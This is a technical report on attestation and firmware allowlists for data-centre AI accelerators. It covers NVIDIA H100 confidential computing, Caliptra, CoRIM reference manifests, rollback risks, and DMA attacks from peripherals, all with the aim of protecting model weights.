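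SPDM lets vendors define their own messages, and a badly designed one can undo most of the guarantees. SPDM authenticates keys, but nothing in the protocol ties a key to a particular piece of hardware. Version 1.3 added more ways to install keys while the protocol is running, which Cremers and colleagues thought should happen only under well-defined procedures. DMTF still maintains the version they analysed, and published release 1.2.4 as *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). The proofs do not automatically cover the functions added in 1.3 and 1.4.

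### Caliptra

A proof about SPDM covers the messages but not the chip that sends them. A chip could follow the protocol and still expose its UDS through a design error, and outsiders usually cannot inspect the design. Caliptra is meant to let them inspect the root of trust. It is an open design for a block that manufacturers can build into processors, GPUs, drives and other data-centre chips.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the Caliptra project. *Caliptra*, a set of slides from CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware organisation that hosts it, describes how the project is run. Anyone may use the design, and anyone who signs a licence agreement may contribute. The four founders make up the technical committee, which decides major issues by a three-quarters vote, so at least three of them must agree. The project's roadmap scheduled version 1.0 for February 2024 and version 2.0, with post-quantum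 algorithms, for April 2025.

When a chip with Caliptra starts, Caliptra creates the chip's DICE identity. The chip's other start-up controller sends measurements of the remaining firmware to Caliptra, which can include them in its signed evidence.

CHIPS Alliance publishes the specification, the firmware and the register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the circuits. Outsiders can check the RTL for any route that lets ordinary firmware read the UDS. They can read the firmware to see what it measures and in what order, and whether it erases each secret in time. They can also look for flaws in the permanent start-up code, which a manufacturer cannot patch after making the chip. Auditors have reviewed the RTL, the start-up code and the firmware under the Open Compute Project's security review programme.

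Publishing the design does not show that a finished chip matches it. A customer can't read the circuits of a GPU by looking at its package, and the manufacturer could have made a mistake or added something. The chip maker also has to supply the memories, the fuses that store permanent values and the source of random numbers, all of which sit in a wrapper outside the core block. A poor random number source could produce a guessable UDS even if the rest of Caliptra were flawless. Caliptra also can't verify that the measurements it receives from the other controller are correct.

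### What a valid signature assumes

A valid signature shows that a genuine chip is running the reported firmware only if the signing key is still secret. The key may have leaked from the factory if the manufacturer injected it, or an attacker may have guessed it because the random numbers were weak. Someone with the chip in hand may also be able to extract it.

The code that takes the measurements must also be trustworthy. Each layer of a DICE chip measures the next, so a compromised start-up program could load altered firmware and report the hash of the approved version. If the attacker had changed the stored start-up program, its own hash would reveal the change. But an attacker who exploits a bug while the approved program is running leaves the stored copy and its hash unchanged. The program still has the correct S₁, so it can compute the approved firmware's key and pass it to the altered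 firmware. The resulting report would match every reference value.

The manufacturer must also have certified the right chip. A new chip can't prove its identity during provisioning because it has no certified key yet, so the factory must identify it by other means. For certificates, the 2023 proofs by Cremers and colleagues apply only when the certified key belongs to an honest device. If an employee persuaded the manufacturer's certificate authority to sign a key stored on a laptop, the laptop could pass as a GPU. To catch this, the Open Compute Project recommends auditing how many certificates the manufacturer signs and how many chips it produces and scraps. A customer can't compare those numbers unless the manufacturer discloses them.

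## What can current AI accelerators attest?

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, were the first commercial GPUs with a confidential computing mode. In this mode the GPU becomes part of a trusted execution environment (TEE) and can give a customer a signed report about itself. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) outline the mode on NVIDIA's behalf in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out many of the missing details in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record their exchanges with an H100, intercepted calls to NVIDIA's closed libraries, and compared the results with the company's patents. Neither work covers Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so their findings may not apply to it.

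The mode works only with a TEE in the host processor. NVIDIA requires Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, which isolate a confidential virtual machine from the rest of the server. The host assigns a GPU to this virtual machine, which runs both the customer's software and NVIDIA's driver.

### The boot chain of an H100

An H100 contains several small processors that run NVIDIA's control firmware. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU's resources, and a security processor called SEC2 decrypts data and checks commands. Gu and colleagues describe the following sequence:

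1. Permanent code in the FSP checks the signature on the FSP's own firmware. If the board has an external root of trust, that chip checks the firmware too.
2. The driver puts two pieces of GSP firmware in ordinary host memory, a small first-stage program and a larger resource manager, and tells the FSP where to find the first.
3. The FSP copies the first-stage program and checks NVIDIA's signature before letting it run.
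4. The first-stage program copies the resource manager into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it on the GSP.

A hostile host can alter the GSP firmware in host memory, but the altered copy fails the signature check. NVIDIA ships this firmware with the driver so that it can update both together. A verifier therefore needs a reference file for the driver version, even though the GPU cannot measure the driver.

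It remains unclear which processors perform some steps in the chain. NVIDIA has attributed attestation to the FSP in a talk and to SEC2 in its patents. The driver's code suggests that on Blackwell, SEC2 can start the GSP. Gu and colleagues consider the difference between the FSP and SEC2 unimportant for security because both are inside the GPU's trusted boundary. But outsiders cannot confirm how either one works because the firmware is closed.

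### How a verifier checks the report

Each GPU has an identity key in its fuses. At start-up, the GPU combines a fused secret with firmware measurements to derive the attestation key that signs its reports, much as in DICE.

The verifier can run inside the customer's confidential virtual machine. It collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. The driver's three include NVIDIA's root certificate, which the verifier replaces with its own copy because a compromised driver could supply a false root and a matching false chain. The verifier then uses NVIDIA's online status service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

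The GPU's attestation report contains 64 measurement records and data identifying the VBIOS and driver versions. The verifier uses these versions to download two reference files from NVIDIA and checks the signature on each file. If every measurement matches the reference values, the customer can give a command that switches the GPU to a "ready" state. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that programs may run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds. Since the customer gives the command, the customer's software should issue it only after the check passes.

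The customer has to trust NVIDIA, which also runs both online services, but never has to take the cloud operator's word in this process.

### Session keys and hidden registers

The driver and the GSP set up an SPDM session and agree on a master secret, from which they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. Conference slides also titled *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) give the total as 44 keys.

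| Part of the GPU | Traffic the keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and responses, memory transfers, fault reports | 6 |
| SEC2 | Submitted work, commands to erase memory | 6 |
| Eight copy engines | Bulk data, with separate keys for each direction and for user and kernel software | 32 |

The copy engines also keep a counter for each channel and direction, and the counter changes with every encrypted message. If an attacker resends an old message, the counter no longer matches and decryption fails.

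Confidential mode also activates a firewall between the host and the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status. The host normally reaches these registers through a 16 MB range of addresses. Gu and colleagues read the whole range with the mode off and then on, making about 4.2 million four-byte reads each time.

| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
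| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

With the mode on, the number of non-zero results fell from about 333,000 to 1,042, a drop of about 99.7%. The slides describe this as hiding 99.78% of the control registers, which is less informative because most of the addresses returned no useful value even with the mode off. NVIDIA has not documented what the remaining 1,042 locations do, and Gu and colleagues want it to explain why the host needs them. The scan covered only reads, so it does not show which settings the host can still change.

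### Weaknesses in the data paths

On the H100, the confidential virtual machine and the GPU can't read each other's protected memory. They exchange data through a shared buffer that the host can read and alter. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that this buffer contains only encrypted data. Gu and colleagues found unencrypted control information in it. They examined six paths between the processor and the GPU:

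- **Commands to the GSP.** The driver encrypts the contents of each command but not the pointers that mark its place in the queue. A hostile host could change these pointers to make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands. The host can find the queue easily because the first entry in its address table is the table's own address.
- **Memory transfers through the GSP.** Transfers of 4,096 bytes take noticeably longer than transfers of up to 256 bytes, so the host can estimate their size from the timing.
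- **Fault reports.** The host can see a pointer move each time the GPU records a memory fault. Faults are rare, so this reveals little.
- **Unified memory.** This feature moves data between processor and GPU memory automatically. The host can alter the queue that feeds commands to SEC2 and might direct it to malicious ones, although SEC2's signature check may stop them from running.
- **Erasing memory.** The driver signs the commands but does not encrypt them, so the host can see when the GPU erases memory. The host can also tamper with the signal that the erasure is complete.
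- **CUDA.** NVIDIA's programming platform carries the customer's model weights, datasets and GPU programs. Its main software is closed, and Gu and colleagues could not determine how well it protects them.

The uncertainty about CUDA matters most to someone trying to protect model weights. Gu and colleagues saw the CUDA software obtain encryption keys and inferred that it encrypts this traffic, but they call their account speculation. In the paths they could inspect, most bulk data was encrypted, and the leaks mainly revealed the timing, order and status of operations. They tested two driver versions and reported all their findings to NVIDIA, so later drivers may behave differently.

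A GPU with these weaknesses can still pass attestation, because they come from the design of NVIDIA's own software.

### What the report leaves out

The GPU measures its firmware and configuration, not the programs the customer runs on it. A customer could load a different GPU program after the attestation check without changing the measurements. SEC2 checks signatures on some commands, but the driver creates those signatures with session keys. They show that a command came from the confidential virtual machine, not that anyone reviewed or approved the program. To control which programs run, the customer has to rely on attestation of the virtual machine and on rules enforced inside it.

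The report does not cover the rest of the server either. NVIDIA reduces one risk by letting the baseboard management controller (BMC) see only basic information about the GPU's health in confidential mode. The GPU also disables its JTAG debug port in this mode. But a valid GPU report does not show whether someone has altered the firmware of the BMC, a network card or a drive. These parts need their own checks, and the operator's records have to establish where the machine is.

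Each GPU's attestation covers only that GPU, not its connections to others. A customer can assign eight Hopper GPUs to one confidential virtual machine, but they exchange data unencrypted over NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs. All eight could pass attestation while someone intercepted that data. Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic.

NVIDIA also offers a development mode that keeps the encryption but turns on performance counters. The full confidential mode disables these counters because an observer could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. A customer with sensitive data should therefore confirm that the GPU is not in development mode before releasing any keys.

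### AMD, Google, AWS and Huawei

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *SoK*, a survey presented at a security conference in February 2026, compared 51 designs for accelerator TEEs. They divided the designs by where the controlling parts sit:

- In the 16 host-type designs, software or firmware on the processor side protects the accelerator. This can work with older accelerators, but in 12 of these designs the accelerator has no attestation module of its own.
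- In the 31 accelerator-type designs, a controller on the chip, its board or attached hardware manages the protection. The H100 belongs here.
- In the four mixed designs, the processor and accelerator share the work. AMD's SEV-TIO and Intel's TDX Connect both do this with TDISP, a standard protocol for bringing a PCIe device into a confidential virtual machine.

The survey found complete attestation on accelerators from only three makers: Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA. Of the 44 devices that researchers had used in these designs, 34 had no attestation at all. This count is weak evidence about the products that AI companies buy today. Eighteen of the 34 were other NVIDIA products, including old gaming cards. The AMD devices were Radeon graphics cards, the Google devices were simulated early TPUs, and the survey included no AWS devices.

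elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post based on public documentation and an October 2025 workshop, covers more recent products from AMD, Google and AWS. The post is a secondary source, and its claims about these chips need confirmation from their makers. The table combines it with the survey.

| Accelerator | What a customer can check | What the customer must take on trust |
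|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | A report signed by the GPU, and one from the host processor | NVIDIA's and the processor maker's certificates and reference values |
| AMD Instinct | The host processor's TEE, with an encrypted link to the GPU through SEV-TIO | Protection inside the GPU |
| Google TPUv7 | A confidential virtual machine on the host | Google's account of the TPU |
| AWS Trainium | Host software, through AWS's Nitro system | AWS's account of the Trainium chip |
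| Huawei Ascend 910A | A report from the accelerator, in a research design | Huawei's certificates, and whether a rented Ascend offers the same feature |

AMD's accelerators are the hardest to judge. elsiejang1 argues that an Instinct GPU has no secure area of its own, so its protection depends on the host processor and the link between them. Wang and colleagues, however, list an on-device root of trust and security manager as parts of the SEV-TIO design. Both can be right, because SEV-TIO is a specification for connecting suitable devices and does not show what a particular Instinct model contains. A customer should ask whether the GPU signs its own report and who certifies its key. Wang and colleagues say AMD plans to put an open-source root of trust such as Caliptra into future GPUs.

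Google's TPUv7 has a root of trust and secure boot, so it probably checks its own firmware. That helps Google, but customers gain little without a report they can verify. A Google representative at the workshop said that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, although elsiejang1 had earlier read two blog posts that suggested they did. The representative also said that more demand might lead Google to add it to the roadmap.

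On AWS, a customer can require proof that approved software is running before releasing the key to a model's weights. That proof covers the host, but the weights then move to a Trainium chip that does not offer the same proof. A post by elsiejang1 compares accelerators largely by whether they encrypt their memory in hardware, which TPUs and Trainium chips do not. This is a poor test for attestation, because the H100 does not encrypt its memory either and, as the post acknowledges, relies on access controls instead. The important difference is that an H100 can sign a report for an outsider.

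Google and AWS design their own accelerators and run the data centres that house them. If a TPU did sign reports, Google would certify the key, publish the reference values and have custody of the chip, so a customer who distrusted Google would gain limited assurance. By contrast, a cloud company that wanted to fake an H100 report would need NVIDIA's help or a key extracted from a chip.

The survey's credit to Huawei is based on GuardAIn, a research design for the Ascend 910A. GuardAIn works without a TEE in the host processor. It also attests to the tasks the accelerator runs, which NVIDIA's GPU report does not.

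### The SL5 Standard's machine requirements

The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) sets requirements for accelerators in "weight enclaves", the isolated networks where a company keeps its most sensitive models. The goal is for each accelerator to remain secure even if an attacker controls the host. The table compares NVIDIA's GPUs with the main requirements.

| Requirement | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
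| Hardware identity and remote attestation | Yes | Yes |
| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | Partly, with help from a TEE in the host | Partly, with help from a TEE in the host |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | No | Yes |
| Tamper protection for compute cores and memory | NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks | NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks |
| Signature checks on all code | Firmware only | Firmware only |

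Some requirements are stricter than the table suggests. Accelerators must authenticate one another before exchanging data, without relying on the host to confirm their identities. Tamper protection must cover every place where confidential data is unencrypted, not just the root of trust. Signature checks must also cover operator binaries, the small programs that carry out individual steps such as a matrix multiplication.

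Thiergart and colleagues also want buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests should confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that the chips produce valid attestation reports, and that they reject unsigned firmware. Such tests could expose a faulty feature that the manufacturer's documents describe as working, although they could miss faults in untested chips.

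### Removing the host processor from the trusted parts

Thiergart and colleagues criticise Blackwell because its memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the host processor. The GPU has its own firewall, but the confidential virtual machine holds the session keys, can configure the GPU, and handles the customer's code and data before they reach the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can therefore steal the data or submit malicious work without touching the GPU's firmware, and the GPU still produces valid reports.

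Gu and colleagues cite twelve works on flaws in processor TEEs, eight on AMD's SEV-SNP and four on Intel's TDX, and note that such flaws require prompt firmware updates. A verifier for an NVIDIA GPU should check the processor's report and firmware version as strictly as the GPU's.

Combining the two reports also creates a privacy problem. When a customer uses Intel TDX with an H100, Intel's attestation service may relay the GPU's evidence. Wang and colleagues warn that this could expose the GPU's identifier and the customer's security policy to the service. They suggest keeping the two checks separate or using cryptographic methods to hide this information.

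NVIDIA's approach has the advantage of letting customers run existing applications without changing them. But nine of the 51 designs in the survey use no processor TEE to protect the workload or the accelerator's software. The driver can allocate memory and schedule work without reading the data, as long as the sensitive contents stay encrypted.

Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for confidential computing on AI accelerators, removes the host processor from the parts that the customer must trust. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the accelerator controls its own memory isolation, and its firmware attests to the sequence of tasks. The SL5 Standard's requirements show how such an accelerator would handle a job:

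1. The data owner checks the accelerator's report and sends encrypted data through the host.
2. The accelerator blocks the host's access to the relevant memory, and only then decrypts the data.
3. The firmware checks that each program has a valid signature and that the programs run in the approved order.
4. The accelerator encrypts the results before it lets the host access that memory again.

The accelerator would block any attempt by the host to read the memory during the computation. The host could still delay or stop the job, but it would never have the session keys or the unencrypted data.

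Checking the order of tasks is necessary because a host could misuse approved programs by rearranging them. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that applies an activation function, a matrix multiplication and then a softmax, which turns numbers into probabilities. Many earlier designs authenticate each command separately, so a malicious host could reorder these steps or add another. Wang and colleagues propose a scheme, building on GuardAIn, in which the model owner and data owner each use their own keys to protect their programs and the permitted sequence. This also makes it harder for either owner to collude with the cloud provider against the other.

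Without waiting for a new accelerator, an organisation could combine many operations into one larger program, called a fused kernel, and verify that it cannot leak data. The host then has fewer separate programs to rearrange. Thiergart and colleagues note that this does not require the chip maker's cooperation but may make the software more complex.

Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of both approaches for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research as an open question. A company that serves one finished model might approve a fixed sequence and use it for months, but researchers who change their training code every day would need constant new approvals. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. They advise buyers to press chip makers for hardware security features while the architecture can still change, because these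 features take years to develop.

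## How is a list of approved devices and firmware made and kept current?

The manufacturer publishes some of the values that a verifier needs, and the operator adds others, such as the identities of the devices it has bought. Someone has to revise the list after every purchase, repair and firmware release. The verifier will admit unwanted devices or firmware if an entry is too broad, and will reject healthy servers and leave them idle if it is too narrow.

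### Four kinds of entry

An allowlist entry can specify a device type, an individual device, an exact firmware measurement, or a rule that covers many firmware versions. The table uses an H100 as the example, with invented values.

| Entry | Example | What it admits by mistake | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device type | Any H100 with a valid NVIDIA certificate | Someone else's H100; an H100 with outdated firmware | One entry per model |
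| One certified identity | The H100 with this public key | That H100 with altered or outdated firmware | One entry per device, changed at every replacement |
| Exact measurement | VBIOS with hash 7f3a | Any H100 that runs this VBIOS, whoever owns it | A new entry for every release and variant |
| Rule | VBIOS signed by NVIDIA, security version 7 or higher | Releases that the operator has not tested | A change only when the minimum rises |

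An operator that wants to admit only its own GPUs with approved firmware has to combine an identity entry with either an exact measurement or a rule. The choice between a measurement and a rule depends on how much the operator trusts the manufacturer's releases. The rule accepts new firmware once NVIDIA signs it, even if the operator hasn't tested it. Exact measurements block untested firmware, but they also block an urgent security fix until someone adds its hash.

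Identity entries can also go out of date when firmware changes. The Open Compute Project notes that some devices keep the same identity key for life, while in others the key changes whenever the first replaceable firmware does. An operator that lists keys of the second kind has to record new ones after such an update. A NIST control on device authentication lets organisations limit authentication to certain devices or types of device, because it is hard to run at scale. Thiergart and colleagues apply that control to accelerators in weight enclaves.

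Exact measurements work best when they cover only what matters for security. The Open Compute Project calls a measurement "brittle" if it includes settings that change often or don't affect security, because healthy devices will then fail verification. It is harder to decide whether to measure the serial numbers that flash memory chips often have from the factory. Measuring them could reveal a swapped chip, but every device would then have its own measurement, and a legitimate repair would change it. NVIDIA leaves serial numbers out of its reference values for the GB200 rack's switch tray and tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value. An operator that wants to detect a swapped chip therefore has to keep its own record of serial numbers, where the device reports them.

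### Reference manifests and the CoRIM format

A reference manifest is a file of reference values. A server contains firmware from several companies, so a verifier needs manifests from all of them in a form it can read. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format, CoRIM, through the Internet Engineering Task Force.

A CoRIM contains one or more records. A typical record pairs a description of a device with its expected values, such as "NVIDIA, ConnectX-7" with four firmware hashes. A record can also identify a single device by its public key, or give a minimum security version instead of a hash. It can attach information to a version, such as a known vulnerability in version 1.0 that version 2.0 does not have.

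The verifier first finds the part of the device's evidence that fits the description, then compares the values. If they match, it records that the manifest's supplier agrees with the device's claim. If not, it records no agreement, and the operator's policy determines what happens to the device.

Manufacturers, distributors and owners can all write manifests. Birkholz and colleagues think the company that knows a component best should ideally supply its values. That company signs the manifest or sends it unsigned over a secure connection. The verifier tracks who vouched for each value, so an operator could require a release to have both the manufacturer's approval and its own after testing.

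Suppliers sometimes make mistakes, so they can mark a new record as replacing an old one, and the verifier must then disregard the old one. An operator can also require a separate list of active records. The verifier activates all the records on that list together, or rejects the list if any are missing, so it never uses a partial update. Without this requirement, every record becomes active as soon as the verifier receives it, and the operator needs another way to retire old ones. A manifest can also have an expiry date.

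CoRIM is still a draft as of version 11, from July 2026, although the working group began its last call for comments in October 2025. Michael Richardson, who reviewed an earlier version for the group, called it "quite complex/tedious" and wanted another implementation, because almost everyone who had implemented the format had also helped to write it. His review appears in the revision history of *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

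Suppliers can extend the CoRIM format with profiles, and a verifier that does not recognise a file's profile must reject the whole file. *Intel profile* (2025), for example, adapts CoRIM to Intel products, including those with TDX. A verifier for a server with Intel processors and NVIDIA network cards may therefore need separate software support for each.

### How NVIDIA publishes its values

NVIDIA distributes the GPU reference files described earlier through its online Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the service also offers CoRIM files for the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards and the BlueField-3. NVIDIA also publishes the ConnectX files with its firmware releases.

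Each file belongs to one firmware release. The manifest for the ConnectX-7 lists a hash for each of four boot stages and a version number for the measurement format. It is short because NVIDIA includes only measurements that affect the card's security.

NVIDIA signs these files with a three-level certificate chain. A root key certifies a key for product manifests, which certifies the key that signs the file. The file contains a link to the last certificate and a hash of it. As with a GPU's certificates, the verifier should check the chain against its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate.

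The network files follow draft 06 of CoRIM, which dates from October 2024. By July 2025, only a special compatibility version of the standard command-line tool could read them. An operator therefore has to maintain both the list and the software that reads the files, and an update to that software could make valid files unreadable.

Reference values for a whole machine are harder to manage because its parts depend on one another. NVIDIA divides the switch tray's firmware into three update packages, each with its own set of reference values. The package for the baseboard management controller (BMC) also contains firmware for a programmable chip, the FPGA. If the FPGA firmware differs between the old and new packages and an operator updates only the BMC, the resulting combination may match neither set of values.

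A verifier could also refuse a healthy machine if it checks the tray in the middle of a firmware update. NVIDIA publishes one set of values for the tray's two NVSwitch chips, which should run the same firmware except for short periods during an update. Some parts also store two copies of their firmware, and the reference values are written for identical copies.

NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* covers the boot records in the trusted platform module (TPM). NVIDIA publishes only the values that stay the same across machines and configurations. An operator that also wants to check site-specific settings has to create those reference values itself by measuring a machine it trusts.

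### Authorised hardware and the component inventory

NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, has separate controls for the allowlist and the inventory. CM-7(9) requires an organisation to identify the hardware it authorises, prohibit the use or connection of any other hardware, and review the list at regular intervals. CM-8 requires an accurate inventory of all the components in a system, without duplicates and in enough detail to track them.

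The allowlist lists what may be in a server, and the inventory records what is there. If a technician steals one of a server's eight GPUs, the other seven still pass attestation and no unauthorised device is present, so only a comparison with the inventory reveals the missing GPU.

An operator also can't build a complete inventory from attestation reports, because some parts don't produce them. The Open Compute Project wants each server to list all its security-relevant devices, whether or not they support attestation. It also allows the server to compare that list with a manifest of expected devices. CoRIM can help because it lets the company that assembles a server sign a statement of which components belong together.

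The Open Compute Project leaves several hard cases to the operator. For example, a new device's certificate may have expired while the device sat in a warehouse, or a device may falsely report that it has no replaceable firmware and so nothing to update.

Lists that comply with the NIST controls can differ widely in strictness, because CM-7(9) lets each organisation define what it authorises. A list that accepts every H100 could satisfy the control, and so could one that names each GPU. The SL5 Standard builds on the NIST catalogue, but in the configuration-management section of version 0.1, Thiergart and colleagues adapt only CM-7(5), the corresponding control for software. They require a deny-all policy for code in weight enclaves and ban interactive programming there.

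### One firmware update

Suppose an operator's network cards run release 13, and the manufacturer publishes release 14 to fix a security flaw. Releases 12 and 13 have security version 6, and release 14 has security version 7. (These numbers are invented.)

1. The operator checks the signatures on the firmware and its manifest, then installs release 14 on a few test servers. It confirms that the cards work and that their measurements match the manifest.
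2. The operator adds the new values to the allowlist before it updates any production server. In the opposite order, each server would fail its next check after the update.
3. The operator updates the cluster in batches and accepts both releases in the meantime.
4. When every server reports release 14, the operator removes release 13 from the list. Spare cards on the shelf still have the old firmware, so staff must update them on an isolated machine before using them.

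An operator could manage the same update by setting a minimum security version instead of listing exact measurements. The two methods accept different releases at each stage.

| Stage | Exact list accepts | Minimum-version rule accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Before release 14 | 13 | 12 and 13 (minimum 6) |
| During the update | 13 and 14 | 12, 13 and 14 (minimum 6) |
| After the update | 14 | 14 (minimum 7) |

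The overlap permits rollback. An attacker who controls an updated server can reinstall release 13 and exploit the flaw, because the old firmware has a valid signature and its measurement is still on the list. A verifier that keeps no history cannot distinguish this server from one still waiting for its update. Under the minimum-version rule, the attacker could also install release 12, which the operator had already replaced.

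An operator can narrow this gap by recording the highest security version each card has reported and rejecting any lower version from that card. It can also raise the minimum for each batch as soon as that batch is finished, so the first servers are exposed for only a day or two even if the whole cluster takes weeks.

Birkholz and colleagues treat security version numbers as values that can only go up, but recognise that several versions may be in use at once and that an older one is not always dangerous. The manufacturer can therefore publish the lowest version it still considers safe, separately from the newest one. If the flaw in release 13 were minor, the manufacturer could leave that minimum at 6 and give operators more time.

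A verifier that requires a minimum security version can keep keys and data from a card that has been rolled back, but it can't stop the card from running the old firmware. A counter in the card can do this by storing the minimum version in fuses or protected memory that nobody can reset. The card then won't start firmware with a lower number. Once the counter is raised, the operator can't go back if the new release turns out to be unreliable, so it makes sense to raise the counter last, after the new release has run for a while.

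Neither method distinguishes between releases with the same security version. If the manufacturer fixes a flaw but forgets to raise the security version, the flawed release still passes, and the operator has to exclude it by its hash.

An attacker can also roll back the allowlist itself. An attacker who cannot forge a signed list might give the verifier last month's copy, which still approves firmware that has since been removed. The verifier should remember the version number of the newest list it has received and refuse older ones. An expiry date limits how long an attacker can keep an old list in use by blocking new ones, but a publishing delay can then make every healthy server fail attestation at once.

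### When healthy servers fail

Even a low error rate causes trouble in a large cluster. A hypothetical cluster has 2,048 servers with 32 checked devices each, which gives 65,536 entries if the operator lists every device. Each check wrongly fails an assumed 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, and a server must pass all 32 checks to join.

Chance that a healthy server fails = 1 − 0.999³² ≈ 3.15%

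Servers refused = 2,048 × 0.0315 ≈ 65

If each server has eight GPUs, about 520 GPUs are idle although nothing is wrong with them. A training job that needed all 2,048 servers would almost never start. To average only one refused server, the operator would need an error rate of about 0.0015% per check.

If the errors are random, the verifier can repeat each failed check. The chance that the same check fails twice is one in a million, so the operator would see a wrongly refused server in only about one of every 15 rounds. But many errors have a lasting cause, such as a missing reference value or a half-finished update, and the device will fail every time. These errors also tend to affect many servers at once. If someone forgets to add the values for a new network card release, every updated server fails.

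Operators are then under pressure to add exceptions. A team with 65 idle servers and a delayed training run can get the servers working in minutes by adding to the list whatever measurements they report. If a server with altered firmware is among those refused, the team has approved that firmware for the whole cluster. That server is hard to spot among about 65 false alarms. The Open Compute Project also lets operators log a failure and carry on, which gets the servers running just as quickly but leaves the altered firmware in place.

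A safer exception covers one device and one measurement for a few days, and records who approved it and why. The team can first reinstall the approved firmware and repeat the check. If the device still fails, they can compare its report with one from a healthy device of the same model to see which measurement differs. Until they can explain the failure, they can use the server for work that involves no model weights or other secrets.

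### Who can change the list

An attacker who can edit the allowlist does not need to defeat attestation, because one false entry could let a compromised server receive the key to the model weights. Changes to the allowlist should therefore require approval from two people. NIST control AC-3(2) requires this for certain privileged actions, and NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation choose which actions need two approvals, with an emphasis on those that involve protected models and their keys.

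A second approval adds little if the approver sees only a long file of hashes. The approver needs to see which entries changed, which release each new hash belongs to and how the test servers performed. The operator also needs to decide in advance what happens if an urgent fix comes out at night and only one authorised person is awake. The fix can either wait for a second approval or go ahead with one, which someone else reviews in the morning.

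The approvers can sign the list with keys kept away from the verifier. An intruder who gets into the verifier's storage can still delete the list or replace it with an old copy, but cannot add an entry without invalidating the signature. Signing doesn't help if the intruder controls the verifier's software, which could skip the signature check or report a pass regardless. The relying party therefore needs some assurance about the verifier, perhaps by having it attested too.

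Owners can also set some limits in the device itself. The Open Compute Project requires a device to store its owner's public key and to accept changes to critical configuration only if they are signed with the matching private key. The owner can use this key pair to authorise a list of the firmware signers that the device will accept. The owner should install the public key as early as possible, because an attacker who installs a different key first can approve malicious updates later.

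None of this protects against a backdoor that the manufacturer has signed. NVIDIA supplies both the firmware and the reference values for its network devices, so even an operator with its own verifier would accept a backdoored release signed by NVIDIA or by someone who had stolen its signing keys.

A public log of firmware versions would make it harder to hide a release made for one customer. The manufacturer would enter the hash of each release in a log that anyone can read and nobody can change without being detected, and verifiers would refuse firmware that is not in it. To give one customer a version with a backdoor, the manufacturer would have to publish its hash, and other customers or researchers could ask why it exists. The Open Compute Project recommends auditing all the firmware that a manufacturer signs, but a private audit would not let customers check for hidden releases themselves.

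The log gives everyone the same list of releases, but a standard release with a backdoor would appear there like any other. To find the backdoor, someone outside the manufacturer would have to examine the source code, compile it and confirm that the result has the published hash. For closed firmware, such as NVIDIA's GPU firmware, the manufacturer would first have to give reviewers access to the code. Until then, an operator can test new releases before approving them and delay those it does not urgently need, but it still depends on the manufacturer to say which firmware is good.

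## How are unapproved peripherals kept out of a server?

An allowlist keeps a peripheral out only if something in the server enforces the list before the peripheral can do harm. A peripheral is any device attached to a computer's processor and memory, such as a network card, drive, GPU or USB stick.

A USB device reports its own type to the computer, so one shaped like a memory stick can register as a keyboard and type commands. On a server, this attack also needs a console where someone is logged in or a boot menu without a password. A USB device can also take data out of the server, either by storing it until someone removes the device or by sending it over a hidden radio.

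Devices on PCIe, the connection for cards and fast drives, can do more damage because they can read and write main memory without going through the processor. Fast devices need this direct memory access (DMA) because the processor would take too long to copy all their data. Without further protection, DMA also gives a malicious card access to passwords, encryption keys and the operating system's code.

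An ordinary USB device has no DMA. It exchanges messages with a controller, so an attacker would have to exploit a flaw in that controller to reach memory. But a USB-C socket may also carry Thunderbolt, which extends PCIe outside the case.

### Thunderclap

The usual defence against DMA attacks is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which sits between devices and main memory. The operating system gives the IOMMU a table of the memory areas that a device may use, and the IOMMU blocks requests for anything else. *Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, 2019) showed that the operating systems of the time used the IOMMU badly.

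Researchers programmed a circuit board to imitate an Intel network card. Earlier attack boards had only tried to read memory, and a basic IOMMU stopped them. This one also worked as a network card, so the operating system loaded a driver for it and gave it access to memory. The researchers switched on the IOMMU where it was available but off by default.

| System | Use of the IOMMU | What the fake card could do | Response |
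|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1, 10 Home and Pro | None | Read and change all memory | Protection for Thunderbolt devices, on machines sold with Windows 10 version 1803 |
| macOS | On by default, with one table for all devices | Read private network traffic; take full control | macOS 10.12.4 blocked the route to full control |
| FreeBSD | Off by default, with a table for each device | Make the kernel run code of the attacker's choice | Treated malicious peripherals as outside its threat model |
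| Linux | Off by default, with a table for each device | Read private network traffic; reach all memory on some machines | IOMMU on for Thunderbolt ports, and the feature behind the full bypass off |

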